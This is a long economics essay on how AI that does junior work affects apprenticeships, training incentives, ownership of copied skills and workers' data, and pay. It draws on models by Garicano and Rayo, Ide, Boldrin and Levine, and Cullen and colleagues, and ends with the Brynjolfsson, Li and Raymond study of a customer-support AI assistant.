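Bonded service would do the same without a lender. An expert who taught everything on the first day in return for an enforceable promise of free work would need about four years and seven months of that work to make the same $736,000. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) mentions a milder version in which graduates work for lower pay for an extended period. Either arrangement would survive the loss of junior work to AI, because the trainee compensates the expert with expert-level work.

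Training loans and agreements to share future income are both hard to enforce. In an interview with Epoch AI, Garicano pointed out that people cannot legally pledge themselves as collateral. Investors who buy a share of someone's future income also risk that the person will choose to work less, because they keep less of what they earn. Loans exist for some business degrees, often with a government guarantee. Professional football was the only business he could name in which whoever trained a worker collects a fee when the worker moves on.

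Cheap copying adds a risk that none of these arrangements handles well. A graduate who borrowed against a $200,000 salary still owes the money if copying halves that salary in the second year. Bonded workers would at least owe work instead of cash, but they would be tied to a trade they might want to leave. Apprentices who pay as they learn can stop at any time.

A government could instead limit how long an apprenticeship lasts. If teaching costs the expert $300,000, about 1.8 years of training would repay it in the example, and the remaining eight years only add to the expert's profit. Garicano and Rayo find that the best contract for the expert and apprentice together is the shortest one that covers the expert's costs. A two-year limit would therefore avoid a great deal of waste, but a one-year limit would end the training. Fudenberg and Rayo find that limits on length or effort increase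 the total gain in some cases but not all, and that combining the two can do better than either alone.

### When AI does the junior work

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, add an AI that does the simpler work and may also make experts more productive. Trainees have nothing to offer in exchange for training until they surpass the AI. The outcome depends mainly on the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained person divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. Garicano and Rayo also describe it as the value of a graduate working with AI relative to what the AI produces alone.

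Their central result is that training stays at least as profitable as it was before AI if the ratio is above $e$. Under the 1/e rule, an expert without AI teaches the trainee enough on the first day to reach $1/e$ of full output. If the ratio is above $e$, the AI's level is below that starting point, so the AI takes over only work that no trainee was doing. Training still lasts $1/i$ years, and any increase in a fully trained expert's output adds to the profit.

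With a ratio below $e$, the trainee has to start higher up, which leaves the expert less knowledge to sell. The 2013 paper had already covered trainees who start above $1/e$ for other reasons: the expert gives nothing away, and the trainee's output again grows at the interest rate until the training is complete. Applied to AI, with $R$ for the ratio, this means that training lasts

$$D = \frac{\ln R}{i}.$$

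The table gives the results at 10% interest when a fully trained expert produces $200,000 a year. The last two columns show values on the first day.

| Ratio | Years of training | Trainee's output at the start | Expert's profit | Trainee's later earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.0 | $73,600 | $736,000 | $736,000 |
| 2 | 6.9 | $100,000 | $693,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1.5 | 4.1 | $133,000 | $541,000 | $1,333,000 |
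| 1.1 | 1.0 | $182,000 | $173,000 | $1,818,000 |

At a ratio of 2, training is three years shorter but the expert loses only 6%, because the trainee produces more from the start. Trainees who find a place do much better than before, since they spend less time working for someone else. The danger is that trainees won't find a place. If taking on a trainee costs the expert $300,000, it stops being worthwhile at a ratio of about 1.2.

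A ratio above $e$ therefore guarantees that the expert's profit rises, but profit can also rise at a lower ratio. Suppose AI raises a finished expert's output from $200,000 to $300,000 and produces $150,000 on its own. The ratio is 2, which is below $e$, yet the expert's profit rises from $736,000 to about $1.04 million. Luis Rayo described this to Kellogg Insight as a race between the floor, which is what AI does alone, and the ceiling, which is what a trained person can do with its help.

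The guarantee also depends on prices. The table values a trainee's entire output at the old price once it exceeds the AI's. If AI output is nearly free, customers may pay only for the difference between the two. At a ratio of 3, that would cut the value of an expert's work from $200,000 to $133,000. Training would still take ten years, but the expert's profit would fall by a third, to $491,000, and a ratio above $e$ would no longer be enough for the guarantee. Competition between identical copies pushes prices down in this way, so the threshold is probably too low for trades in which many firms can run the same AI.

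Teaching also takes time, which the basic model ignores. In *Working to Learn*, Fudenberg, Georgiadis and Rayo cap the speed of learning and find that training then has a fast stage at a constant wage, followed by a deliberately slow stage at a rising one. They compare this to a doctorate, where students first get a stipend and a lot of teaching and later have to work as assistants. A more capable AI would lengthen the period when beginners are learning but can't yet do anything useful, and someone would have to support them through it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that people will need time set aside for practice they used to get on the job.

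A subsidy could fill the gap. At a ratio of 1.1, an expert who faces a $300,000 cost and a $173,000 profit would need $127,000. Singapore already refunds up to 90% of wage costs to firms that provide certified training, according to Garicano's Silicon Continent post. But at a ratio of 2, the same expert would train people without help, so a subsidy for every trainee would go largely to firms that didn't need it. Garicano also suggests that competitors could share training costs through an industry consortium. That brings back Becker's problem, because a firm that stayed out could still hire the graduates.

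A government would have to know the ratio in each trade to aim a subsidy well. Garicano told Epoch AI that nobody had measured it, and his interviewer, Anson Ho, pointed out that any measurement might be out of date within three years. The model also assumes that AI learns a trade in roughly the same order as people, starting with the simple tasks. If AI did the hard parts and humans made the easy corrections, beginners would still have useful work to offer. Garicano accepted that this "would be a different world".

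### The same number of juniors, with weaker mentors

Garicano and Rayo study one expert and one trainee, while Ide studies a whole economy and finds that automation can damage training even if every junior keeps a job. In his model, novices inherit the skill of the expert they work beside, so it matters a great deal who that expert is.

Each working expert needs the same number of novices, and that number is above one. There are as many experts as novices, so not every expert can have a team. In Ide's numerical example an expert needs 1.7 novices, so only the best 59% of experts get them and the rest drop out. The next generation learns only from that top group. Output therefore grows each period by a factor of

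$$(\text{novices per expert})^{\theta},$$

where $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1, is larger when the very best experts are further ahead of the others. Ide sets it at 0.5, which gives growth of 30% per period.

Machines then take over some of the entry-level tasks, and each expert needs only 1.2 novices. All the novices still find work, because those the top experts no longer need go to weaker experts who previously had no team, so 83% of experts now train someone. Output immediately rises by 68%. Machines are twice as productive as novices at the tasks they take over, which raises output by 41%, and the additional experts who can now produce raise it by a further 19%. But growth falls from 30% to under 10% per period, because more of the next generation has learned from mediocre mentors. The initial gain is gone after three periods, or about thirty years if a period is ten years, as the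 discount rate in the example suggests. Even leaving out the cost of the machines, the discounted value of all output from the start of automation is 17.5% lower than it would have been without it.

Top experts automate even when novices lose more than the experts gain, because novices cannot pay them not to. Suppose a junior's work is worth $60,000 to a leading partner, a machine would bring in $80,000 after costs, and losing the position would reduce the junior's lifetime income by $100,000. The junior would pay the partner $20,000 or more to keep the position, if they had the money. Without it, the most they can offer is to work for free, since wages can't go below zero. That is worth only $60,000 to the partner, who buys the machine. Automation also reduces the value of juniors' labor, which is all they have to offer.

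Ide thinks this floor helps explain why elite firms reject so many applicants (McKinsey accepts 0.6%), though he acknowledges that firms also screen for ability. He has better evidence that early placements matter. Economists who graduated in a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions and were less productive researchers for years afterwards. Young engineers at one large company got more feedback, and later wrote better code, when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues. Neither finding involves automation. Several studies find weaker junior employment in occupations exposed to AI, but Ide notes that they do not track where the affected juniors went, so his mechanism remains untested.

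Automation can also have an opposing scale effect, because an expert who uses the time machines save to take on more projects may end up with more juniors in total. For example, if each case needs three juniors and each junior needs 100 hours of supervision, a partner with 600 hours a year for supervision can run two cases with six juniors. If software that needs 20 hours of supervision replaces one junior on each case, the partner can run 2.7 cases, but with only 5.5 juniors. Even software that needed no supervision would only bring the number back to six. The number of juniors rises above six only if automation saves more of the partner's time than the replaced junior took up, perhaps because the rest of the case becomes easier to oversee. Ide considers displacement the better description of generative AI so far.

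New work for juniors is more promising. Spreadsheets replaced clerks' arithmetic but created jobs for junior analysts, who cleaned up data and checked complicated formulas. In Ide's example of a technology that creates work for juniors, top experts hire more novices, output immediately rises by 24%, and growth rises from 30% to 48% per period. Garicano suggested to Epoch AI that firms might train a smaller number of juniors by having them review AI output. This could be useful new work for juniors, but beginners can't correct mistakes they can't see. Garicano made much the same point about pupils who hand in essays written by ChatGPT.

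Ide's remedies include taxes or limits on tools that automate entry-level work, and subsidies for junior posts. A subsidy for junior jobs in general wouldn't address the problem he describes, because the number of those jobs hasn't changed. The subsidy would have to go to posts with the best mentors, which in practice could mean paying the most profitable law firms and banks to hire. A tax would also have to be selective, because in an extension of the model, automating tasks that give novices no real contact with an expert doesn't harm learning. Fudenberg and Rayo would disagree about some of those tasks, since in their model novices do work such as photocopying in exchange for lessons, even though the work itself teaches them nothing.

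### Schools that train for the wrong jobs

Better schooling could avoid several of these difficulties. Rayo told Kellogg Insight that universities might train students to be immediately worth more to a firm than AI alone, mainly by teaching general principles that apply to many kinds of work. The firm would then not have to support beginners through their unproductive stage.

In the 2013 model, this helps employers only up to a point. Once graduates start above both the AI's level and $1/e$ of full output, any further knowledge they gained at school is knowledge the expert can no longer sell them. Very good schools could therefore make apprenticeships less profitable, and firms might offer fewer of them, although graduates would also need them less. Public money would also fund training that juniors used to receive in exchange for their work.

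Schools also have to choose the right skills. *Training for Obsolescence?* (Peterson, 2025) models an education planner who sees that AI makes some skills easier to teach but does not foresee that it will also reduce what those skills earn. Suppose an hour of teaching produces either one unit of coding skill worth $10 or one unit of judgement worth $15. The planner teaches judgement. An AI tutor then doubles what students learn in an hour of coding, making the hour worth $20 at today's wages, so the planner switches to coding. By the time the students graduate, AI coding tools have halved the value of a unit of coding skill to $5, so each hour of lessons has earned them $10 instead of the $15 they would have earned from judgement.

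The mistake grows as AI spreads. It gets worse if the planner also ignores qualities such as persistence, which students develop by struggling with the kind of work that AI makes easier. Peterson adds a case in which a little coding and a lot of coding both remain valuable but a moderate amount does not, and the planner steers students toward the moderate amount.

The argument here depends on the same skills being both easy to teach with AI and easy to automate. Peterson tested this with a pilot survey of 20 educators, who rated how much AI would improve the teaching of various skills. He compared their ratings of 90 skills with an index of how replaceable each skill would be over the next five to ten years. The rank correlation was 0.38, which means that in about 69% of pairs, the skill that scored higher on teaching also scored higher on replaceability. Procedural skills with checkable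 answers tended to score high on both.

This is thin support because the educators were a convenience sample and a language model produced the replaceability index, so the survey compares one set of expectations with another. The economic model's result also depends on the assumption that planners don't look ahead. A planner who expected coding wages to fall would have kept teaching judgement. Students might correct part of the error by avoiding courses whose graduates can't find work, but they would be reacting to the wages of people who enrolled years earlier.

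### Knowledge that nobody is paid to produce

Some learning happens without a teacher or employer. Ide describes a 2026 paper by Acemoglu and colleagues in which AI agents replace people's own efforts to learn and so erode the stock of public knowledge. For example, a programmer who spends an afternoon tracking down an obscure fault may post the solution online, where thousands of others can use it. If the programmer asks an AI agent to fix the fault instead, they save the afternoon and post nothing. Using the agent is a sensible choice for each programmer, because most of the benefit of the post would have gone to strangers.

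Loans and bonded service would not help here, because the programmer's post raises other people's earnings, and these schemes only let trainees pay for knowledge that will raise their own. A subsidy could work only if it paid people to share what they had found out, and it would have to grow as AI improved, because giving up an afternoon to do so would seem increasingly wasteful to the programmer.

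## Models of who keeps the value of the first copy

A programmer who posts a fix online gives away its value, but a firm that owns the first copy of a skill can charge for every hour its copies work. The firm decides how much to spend on training based on what it expects to charge. Experts, employers, AI developers, customers and the firms that own the compute all have a claim on the value of the skill.

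### One owner or two

In the hypothetical trade used earlier to explain Hanson's rule, training costs $400,000 and a copy costs $5 an hour to run. A thousand copies that each work 2,000 hours a year supply two million hours. If the owner can hold the price at $100 an hour, the copies earn $190 million a year after running costs, enough to recover the cost of training within a day.

An owner of many copies also has much more reason than any individual worker to improve the skill. Suppose $50,000 of further training would make the work worth $1 more an hour. A person who works 2,000 hours a year for 20 years would get back only $40,000, while the sole owner of a thousand copies working the same hours would gain $2 million in the first year. A skill may therefore keep improving after people have stopped learning it.

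All of this depends on the $100 price. If a second firm trains an equally good copy, competition may push the price down to $5.02, which just covers both firms' costs. Each firm then has a margin of two cents an hour, or $20,000 a year, and customers keep almost all of the $190 million. If the firms compete less and the price settles at $60, each earns $55 million and customers save $80 million.

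The first owner therefore gains far more from keeping rivals out than from cutting training costs. Halving the training cost saves $200,000 once, while a price war costs nearly $190 million a year. The owner would profit from spending heavily on secrecy, lawyers, or exclusive contracts with the experts a rival would need to learn from. If there are only a few such experts, they could charge much more for agreeing not to teach anyone else than for the teaching itself.

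### Can competition pay for a first copy?

If rivals can copy a skill without training their own version, even the two-cent margin may disappear. Economists debated this problem with songs, drugs and software long before AI models could do skilled work.

Paul Romer's theory of economic growth starts from the fact that ideas are what he calls nonrival, meaning any number of people can use the same one at once. Nearly all the cost of a nonrival good comes before the first sale, so an inventor never recovers it if competition pushes the price down to the cost of one more copy. In Romer's account, inventors need some power over the price, which exclusive rights such as patents and copyrights can give them. Romer wrote in 1990 that replicating a design costs almost nothing compared with creating it, but added, "This is not true of the ability to add" (quoted in Pollock 2005). Each person had to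 learn arithmetic separately, but AI now makes many abilities as easy to replicate as a design.

Boldrin and Levine (2002), in *Perfectly Competitive Innovation*, deny that inventors need exclusive rights. In their model there are no patents or copyrights, and anyone who buys a copy can immediately start making and selling more. But copying takes time, so the first copy is scarce for a while. Its buyer also acquires everything its descendants will earn. In the simplest version of the model, from Boldrin and Levine (2005), the first copy sells for

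$$q_0 = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (\beta\delta)^t\, p(\beta^t).$$

Each copy becomes $\beta$ copies every period, $\delta$ is the value today of a dollar received one period later, and $p(k)$ is what one copy earns in a period when there are $k$ copies. Someone will produce the first copy if $q_0$ is at least the cost of producing it.

Faster copying can raise the price of the first copy. Suppose that a single copy earns $50 an hour in its first year, or $100,000, and that the skill becomes obsolete after the second year. Suppose also that demand responds strongly to price, so that the hourly price only halves when the number of copies quadruples. If there are 100 copies in the second year, each earns $5 an hour and together they earn $1 million. If there are 10,000, each earns 50 cents an hour and together they earn $10 million. Ignoring interest and running costs, the inventor can sell the first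 copy for $1.1 million if there will be 100 copies and $10.1 million if there will be 10,000.

If demand responds weakly to price, so that four times as many copies cut the price to a sixteenth, 100 copies earn only $1,000 in total in the second year, and the first copy sells for $101,000. The economist Benjamin Klein thought it was arbitrary to assume a strong response. Clement (2002) reports in *Was Napster Right?* that Klein asked why record companies didn't price CDs as low as possible if lower prices brought in more money. Boldrin and Levine later replied that real sellers have production costs and limited capacity, so their prices don't settle whether demand responds strongly.

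With weak demand, almost all of the $101,000 comes from the year in which only one copy exists. In *24/7 competitive innovation*, Quah (2002) let people act faster and faster as technology advances, and found that competitive markets then fail to support innovation, as in the traditional view. In the example, if copying takes an hour instead of a year, the inventor's head start is worth $50. Boldrin and Levine concede that this part of the price vanishes as copying becomes instant, and their case then depends on strong demand. Quah also found that competition could be efficient under other assumptions, one of which is that consumers as well as owners can make and sell copies.

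Running costs create a further problem for copied skills. Boldrin and Levine consider a business like DVD rental, in which delivering each disc takes some labour. Similarly, an AI copy needs some compute for every hour it works. Suppose each copy in the strong-demand example costs $5 an hour to run. With 100 copies, the price has already fallen to $5, and the entire $1 million pays for hardware and power. More copies would have no customers. The second year now adds nothing to the price of the first copy, which sells for $90,000, or for $45 if copying takes an hour. Boldrin and Levine describe this as the closest their theory comes to the conventional view.

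An exclusive right would help the inventor at the customers' expense. A sole owner would run only 25 copies in the second year, charge $10 an hour and keep $250,000 after running costs. The right would make the first copy worth $340,000, so if training cost $300,000, someone would pay for it with the right but not without it. If training cost $80,000 and copying took a year, someone would pay for it even under competition, and the right would only double the price and cut the hours customers get by three-quarters. Robert Lucas, another growth theorist, told Clement that Boldrin and Levine had worked out their theory correctly and that the issue was where it applied. He expected people to go on writing songs without copyright but doubted that firms would spend millions on drugs that rivals could quickly copy. Romer thought that prizes or public funding might work better than patents.

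Pollock separates two steps that Boldrin and Levine treat as one. Imitation gives a rival its first working copy, and reproduction copies it. Once a rival has one copy, it can reproduce as many as it likes, so it has no reason to pay for another. The inventor's protection therefore depends on how slow and expensive imitation is. A developer that keeps its model on its own computers and sells only the model's work never hands over a copy, so the $95 margin lasts until rivals manage to imitate the model. One way to do so is distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one.

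Boldrin and Levine cite financial securities as a market where innovators do well without exclusive rights. Competitors soon copy a new security, yet the bank that invented it keeps a dominant share because it understands the product better. This example is weak support for their view when the skill itself is for sale, because anyone who copies the skill also gets that understanding.

Even in Boldrin and Levine's theory, some worthwhile skills go untrained. Suppose a skill would cost $400,000 to train and be worth $1 million to its users, but the first copy would sell for only $300,000. Customers would get the other $700,000 of value without paying for it, so the sale wouldn't cover the cost of training and nobody would train the skill. Boldrin and Levine suggest that sellers might take orders in advance. Quah doubts that such schemes solve the problem, which arises because an inventor can't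 produce half an idea for half the cost.

### The best seller and the scarcest input

In the models so far, all copies are equally good. Sherwin Rosen's 1981 article *The Economics of Superstars* explains what can happen when sellers differ in quality. Rosen considered markets, such as entertainment, where customers don't think several mediocre performances add up to one excellent one, and where a performer can reach a bigger audience at little extra cost. A slightly better performer can then attract most of the audience and earn many times as much as the next best.

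Suppose two AI models can each prepare a tax return at a running cost of $5. One saves the average client $1,000 and the other saves $1,100. The weaker model's owner can't charge less than $5 without losing money, so the better model's owner can charge just under $105 and still win every client. With a million clients, the better model's owner makes almost $100 million a year and the other owner makes nothing. If two human advisers had the same difference in skill and each could see 500 clients a year, the better one would earn only $50,000 more.

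A second seller is therefore much less of a threat if its copy is slightly worse. But the leader can charge only for the difference between the two. If the weaker model improves until it saves clients $1,090, the leader's annual profit falls to about $10 million, even though it keeps every client and its own work is no worse. A seller can therefore have a monopoly's share of sales while customers get most of the value. Where clients disagree about which model is best, as they do about singers, more than one seller can survive.

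Owners of compute profit when hardware is scarce, whoever owns the skill. Suppose many firms have equally good copies, but there is only enough hardware to run a thousand of them, and customers would pay $100 an hour for the two million hours those copies can work. The firms bid against each other for hardware until nearly all of what customers pay goes to the hardware's owners. Boldrin and Levine give the general rule that under competition, only the owners of something in fixed supply earn a rent.

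Compute owners also don't need to guess which skill will be valuable, because the same chips can prepare tax returns one day and translate contracts the next. The owners can charge what the best-paid use is worth, but Korinek and Suh expect these high returns to last only until investors have built enough compute.

### When knowledge can leave its holder

An accountant whose methods are already in the employer's software may have much less to withhold than a star singer, who can refuse to make the next record. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) examine how putting workers' knowledge into software affects who owns a business and who makes its decisions. They use the property-rights theory of the firm, developed by Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore. In this theory, contracts cannot cover everything, so ownership matters because it determines what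 each side could do if they fell out.

One of Hitzig and Brynjolfsson's examples is a chain of cafés with a headquarters and local managers. In slides that set out a simpler version of their model (2025), they assume that the two sides split the gain from working together equally. Each side therefore gets half of what its extra effort adds to their joint profit, plus half of what that effort would add to its own profit if it had to carry on alone.

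Suppose a café manager could spend a week learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. The week would cost her $700 and add $1,000 to the profit she and the chain make together. If she owned the café and its ovens, it would also add $600 to what she could earn without the chain. She would get half of each gain, or $800, so she would do it. If headquarters owned the ovens, she couldn't bake after falling out with the chain. She would get only $500, so she wouldn't do it.

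Headquarters gains no such incentive from owning them, because the ovens are useless without the manager's local knowledge. The manager should therefore own the ovens. Friedrich Hayek took roughly this view of the economy as a whole, arguing in a 1945 essay that people on the spot should make decisions because they know things that nobody can pass on to a central planner.

If AI can learn local tastes from sales records, headquarters can own the knowledge as well as the ovens. It could then run the café without the manager, so it has the stronger incentive to invest, perhaps in better forecasts. Ownership should now go to whichever side's efforts matter more. Headquarters has a further advantage if the cafés are worth more when one planner coordinates them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that central ownership is certain to produce more in total if

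$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,a\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of managers and $K$ is the number of cafés whose information headquarters can handle. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort by $\lambda$, and $a$ is the fraction of the effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could get alone. For a chain of 100 cafés with $a$ at 0.2, $\lambda$ has to exceed 2.4 if headquarters can keep track of only half the cafés. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, the threshold falls to 1.2.

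Mrs. Fields Cookies did something like this in the 1980s with an expert system run from its headquarters. The system gave each shop instructions on when to mix dough, which cookies to promote and when to give away samples. According to the co-founder Debbi Fields, the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central staff decided what each one would stock. These cases support the prediction about who makes decisions, but they are less informative about pay because neither shows what happened to the wages of managers who no longer had to plan.

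Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that the opposite could also happen, with a local owner doing without headquarters if headquarters' own knowledge becomes transferable. For example, an independent café with a good AI model for purchasing and accounts would have less reason to join a chain. They also expect people to keep decisions that depend on rare cases or on what someone can see and feel on the spot, though they think such decisions will become a smaller part of the economy.

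Central ownership may be efficient and still discourage learning. The manager in the example stops studying the neighbourhood once headquarters owns everything. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson warn of a cycle in which centralisation gives people less reason to acquire skills, and having fewer skilled people makes further centralisation more attractive.

### Bargaining over recorded work

Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, look more closely at how employers acquire the knowledge. Many of them already record calls, screens and messages, and can use the recordings to train AI. In the model, a firm and its workers bargain over pay in two successive periods. What workers reveal in the first period trains an AI that the firm can use in the second, either alone or to assist an unskilled replacement. Second-period pay is

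$$w = \gamma\,(\theta - \alpha),$$

or zero if $\alpha$ is larger than $\theta$. Here $\theta$ is the worker's output, $\alpha$ is what the firm could produce in that job with the AI instead, and $\gamma$ is the share of the gain from an agreement that goes to the worker.

Suppose a firm has two workers, Ana and Ben, who each produce $100,000 a year and receive half of what the firm gains by employing them. Without AI, they earn $50,000 each. If recordings of a year's work can train an AI that produces $60,000 a year in either job, the firm could use the AI instead of either worker. Employing each of them then adds only $40,000, so their pay falls to $20,000 each. The firm keeps an extra $30,000 a year from each worker, even if it never uses the AI.

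Workers who expect this may withhold their knowledge, for instance by discussing difficult cases on private phones or writing vague documentation. Suppose Ana and Ben can easily hide half of what they know, which also halves their output in the first year. The AI then produces only $30,000, and second-year pay is $35,000 instead of $20,000. But the firm expects them to hold back, so it pays each of them only $25,000 in the first year. Over the two years each earns $60,000, compared with $70,000 if both had shared everything and $100,000 without AI.

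The firm also loses, making $90,000 from each job over the two years instead of the $100,000 it would have made without AI. A binding promise never to train AI on the recordings would therefore leave all three better off. Cullen and colleagues analyse an extreme case in which workers lose nothing by hiding knowledge and every worker's recordings improve the AI. Workers then contribute nothing in the first period and the firm produces nothing.

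Ana's secrecy is useless if Ben shares everything, because the firm can train an equally good AI on his recordings alone. Workers are therefore more willing to share what they know when their colleagues already have. With the same people and the same technology, a workplace could settle into either general secrecy or general openness.

One remedy is to let workers own the recordings of their work and sell them to the firm, the option that workers in the paper's survey liked best. This removes the reason for secrecy. But if Ana refuses to sell in the second year, the firm loses nothing because it still has Ben's recordings, so it will pay her nothing for hers. The same is true for Ben if he refuses. Neither worker can charge for the recordings, even though the two sets together make an AI worth $60,000 in each job.

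When Ana and Ben own the recordings jointly and bargain together, the firm has no recordings and no workers if they refuse. The table compares second-year outcomes for each job, assuming both workers shared everything in the first year.

| Who controls the recordings | Worker's pay, AI produces $60,000 | Firm's profit, AI produces $60,000 | Worker's pay, AI produces $120,000 | Firm's profit, AI produces $120,000 |
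|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may train AI on them | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| The firm | $20,000 | $80,000 | $0 | $120,000 |
| Each worker separately | $20,000 | $80,000 | $0 | $120,000 |
| The workers jointly | $50,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

Joint ownership protects workers' pay when the AI is worse than they are, and raises it when the AI is better. The benefit comes entirely from workers withholding the recordings together. Without AI, joint bargaining would make no difference in this model, because each worker's output is separate and each would get half of their own output either way.

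Individual ownership gives Ana and Ben each a bonus in the first year. If the firm hired only Ben that year, his recordings would be the only ones available, and he could charge for them in the second year. Hiring Ana as well saves the firm $30,000 on Ben's second-year pay, and she gets half of that on top of her usual $50,000. The same goes for Ben. Each earns $85,000 over two years, less than the $100,000 they would earn without AI. With three or more interchangeable workers, the bonus disappears because the firm can leave out any one of them and still have a spare set of recordings. Cullen and colleagues prove that every worker is then worse off than without AI, however strong their bargaining position.

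An expert whose knowledge nobody else has is in a much better position. Suppose that only Ana's recordings can train the AI, which produces $120,000 in each job. If she refuses to sell, output falls from $120,000 to nothing in her job and from $120,000 to $100,000 in Ben's. She is worth $140,000 to the firm and earns $70,000, while Ben earns nothing. Cullen and colleagues point out that even when the firm owns the recordings, it may pay such an expert a high starting wage, because having her there will raise output in many other jobs.

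A union could also break apart here, because if Ana and Ben shared equally under joint ownership, she would get $60,000, $10,000 less than she could get alone. The union could give her a larger share, but its members would have to agree on how much of the AI's value came from her. The model leaves out such disputes by treating the union as a single bargainer that cares only about total pay. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that high- and low-skilled workers' data may differ dramatically in value, which could cause serious friction. They also note that workers produce the data with the employer's equipment and intellectual property, so the legal basis for workers to own it is unclear. US copyright law generally gives employers the rights to what their staff produce on the job.

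The model has only one firm, so it may overstate the power of joint ownership. If a competitor's staff sell similar recordings to an AI developer, the firm can buy the finished AI and no longer needs its own workers' data. Those workers would then be in Ana's position after Ben had sold. To prevent this, a union would have to cover most people with the skill, including those in other countries.

### Selling the skill and answering for the work

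Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that senior professionals will rationally turn their own know-how into the data that trains their replacements. They call this the "Codifier's Curse". Training a replacement could be rational partly because one expert's data can substitute for another's. Suppose a developer offers each of 100 radiologists $20,000 to explain how they read scans, and the resulting AI will cost every radiologist $300,000 in future earnings. If the developer needs only 99 of them, a radiologist who refuses gives up the $20,000 and still loses the $300,000. All 100 therefore accept, and each ends up $280,000 worse off.

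If the developer instead needs one particular radiologist, that person can demand compensation for the whole $300,000, and perhaps a share of the developer's profit. But the radiologist has no reason to ask for compensation on behalf of colleagues, who will lose just as much.

Catalini, Hui and Wu expect pay for any work that firms can measure to fall towards the cost of compute, however prestigious or slow to learn the work is. They think the value will move to checking the results and taking responsibility for them. In their account, the cost of doing a task with AI keeps falling as compute gets cheaper, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time. If an AI drafts a contract for $5 and a lawyer charges $200 for the hour it takes to check it, the lawyer gets nearly all of the $205. They describe firms organised like a sandwich, in which people decide what they want, machines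 produce it, and people check and vouch for it.

How well checking AI output protects experts depends on the trade. A program that sorts a list correctly is easy to test by machine, so checking it pays little. It is harder to know whether a contract will hold up in ten years. But each time a lawyer corrects a clause, the firm gets another example for training an AI to find such mistakes. Catalini, Hui and Wu warn against using AI to check AI, because the two may share blind spots and give firms false confidence. They also think competition will push firms to use unchecked work anyway, since the firm gets the savings while other people bear much of the risk. Lawyers who check contracts could then lose business even if their checks were worth the money.

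Taking responsibility for errors can be lucrative even for a firm that has none of the original skill. Suppose that one in every 10,000 AI-drafted contracts contains an error that costs $1 million. The expected loss is $100 a contract, and a firm that promises to cover it might charge $120, leaving $20 for firms to compete over. An insurer, the AI's developer, or a law firm that knows which contracts are risky could earn that $20.

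Large firms have an advantage in guaranteeing the work of copied experts because the guarantor may have to pay for many errors at once. A thousand copies of one lawyer may all misread the same new law in the same week, whereas an insurer that covers a thousand human lawyers can expect most of their mistakes to be unrelated.

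## Experiments and interviews with workers whose skill is copied

In the models of recorded work, a firm can turn what its best workers do into software and give it to the rest. A large American software company did this with its customer-support staff in 2020 and 2021. Its agents, who work mostly from offices in the Philippines, answer technical questions from small-business owners by text chat. An outside AI firm took OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and trained it further on the company's past chats. Labels on the chats recorded how long each one took and whether the agent solved the problem, and the training gave more weight to chats by top performers. The resulting assistant suggested replies that agents could send, edit or ignore.

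In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 received the assistant. Agents had to attend a three-hour training session before using it, and only two people ran the sessions, so members of the same team started in different months. This allowed the researchers to compare the change in agents' output after they got the assistant with the change among agents who did not yet have it.

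Agents with the assistant solved about 15% more problems an hour, an increase of 0.3 from the two they had solved before. Managers decided who got the assistant first and tended to pick better agents. Without adjusting for those differences, the estimated gain would have been 24%. The company had also run a small pilot in which it randomly chose about 25 of 50 agents to receive the assistant. The results were similar, but the researchers did not know who the other 25 were, so they compared the agents who received the assistant with all agents who did not have it.

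### Who gained from the copy

The least skilled fifth of agents solved 36% more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. Agents in their first month solved 0.7 more problems an hour, while those with more than a year in the job showed no gain. New agents who had the assistant from the start solved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a level that others took eight to ten months to reach.

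The best agents handled slightly more chats an hour, but they solved a slightly smaller share of problems and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant's suggestions may have distracted these agents, or led them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one. These agents also followed the suggestions more often over time. That could eventually make the assistant worse, because the company keeps training it on top agents' chats.

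There is some direct evidence that the assistant spread the best agents' way of working. Researchers scored how similar chats were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity between strong and weak agents' chats was 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 with it. The same agent's chats from different months score only 0.67, so the increase closed about half of the gap between 0.55 and that level. However, a change in what customers asked about could also have made the chats more alike.

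The assistant also drew on more cases than any one agent had seen. It shortened chats by about 10% for the most common subjects, such as payroll, and by 14% for fairly uncommon ones. An individual agent might rarely see these less common subjects, but the company had handled them many times.

A randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), produced a similar pattern. Support agents with an AI assistant worked faster and got higher ratings, and the agents with the lowest ratings beforehand improved most. But customers came back with unresolved problems about as often as before, so the higher ratings may come more from the agents' speed and manner than from better solutions.

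### When the assistant stopped working

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used outages of the American company's system, which lasted minutes or hours, to check whether agents had learned anything. Agents who lost the assistant a month after getting it were barely faster than before they had it. After three months with the assistant, agents finished chats faster during outages than they had before getting it. The improvement came from agents who had followed the assistant's suggestions closely from the start, while those who had mostly ignored them were no faster.

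These results are less solid than the main ones. The authors estimate that chats were 15% to 25% shorter during failures of the assistant, compared with 10% to 15% shorter when it was working. Learning cannot easily explain why agents would be faster without help than with it. Failures were rare, and the chats during them may have been of a different kind, as the authors acknowledge. They also had no record of whether individual chats ended in a solution, so agents may have learned to finish sooner without getting better at diagnosing faults.

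### What the best agents were paid

If all 1,636 agents had worked at once, the extra 0.3 problems per agent per hour would have equalled the output of about 250 agents without the assistant. Top performers supplied much of the skill behind that gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay, and they discuss rewarding workers for training data only as something firms may need to do in future.

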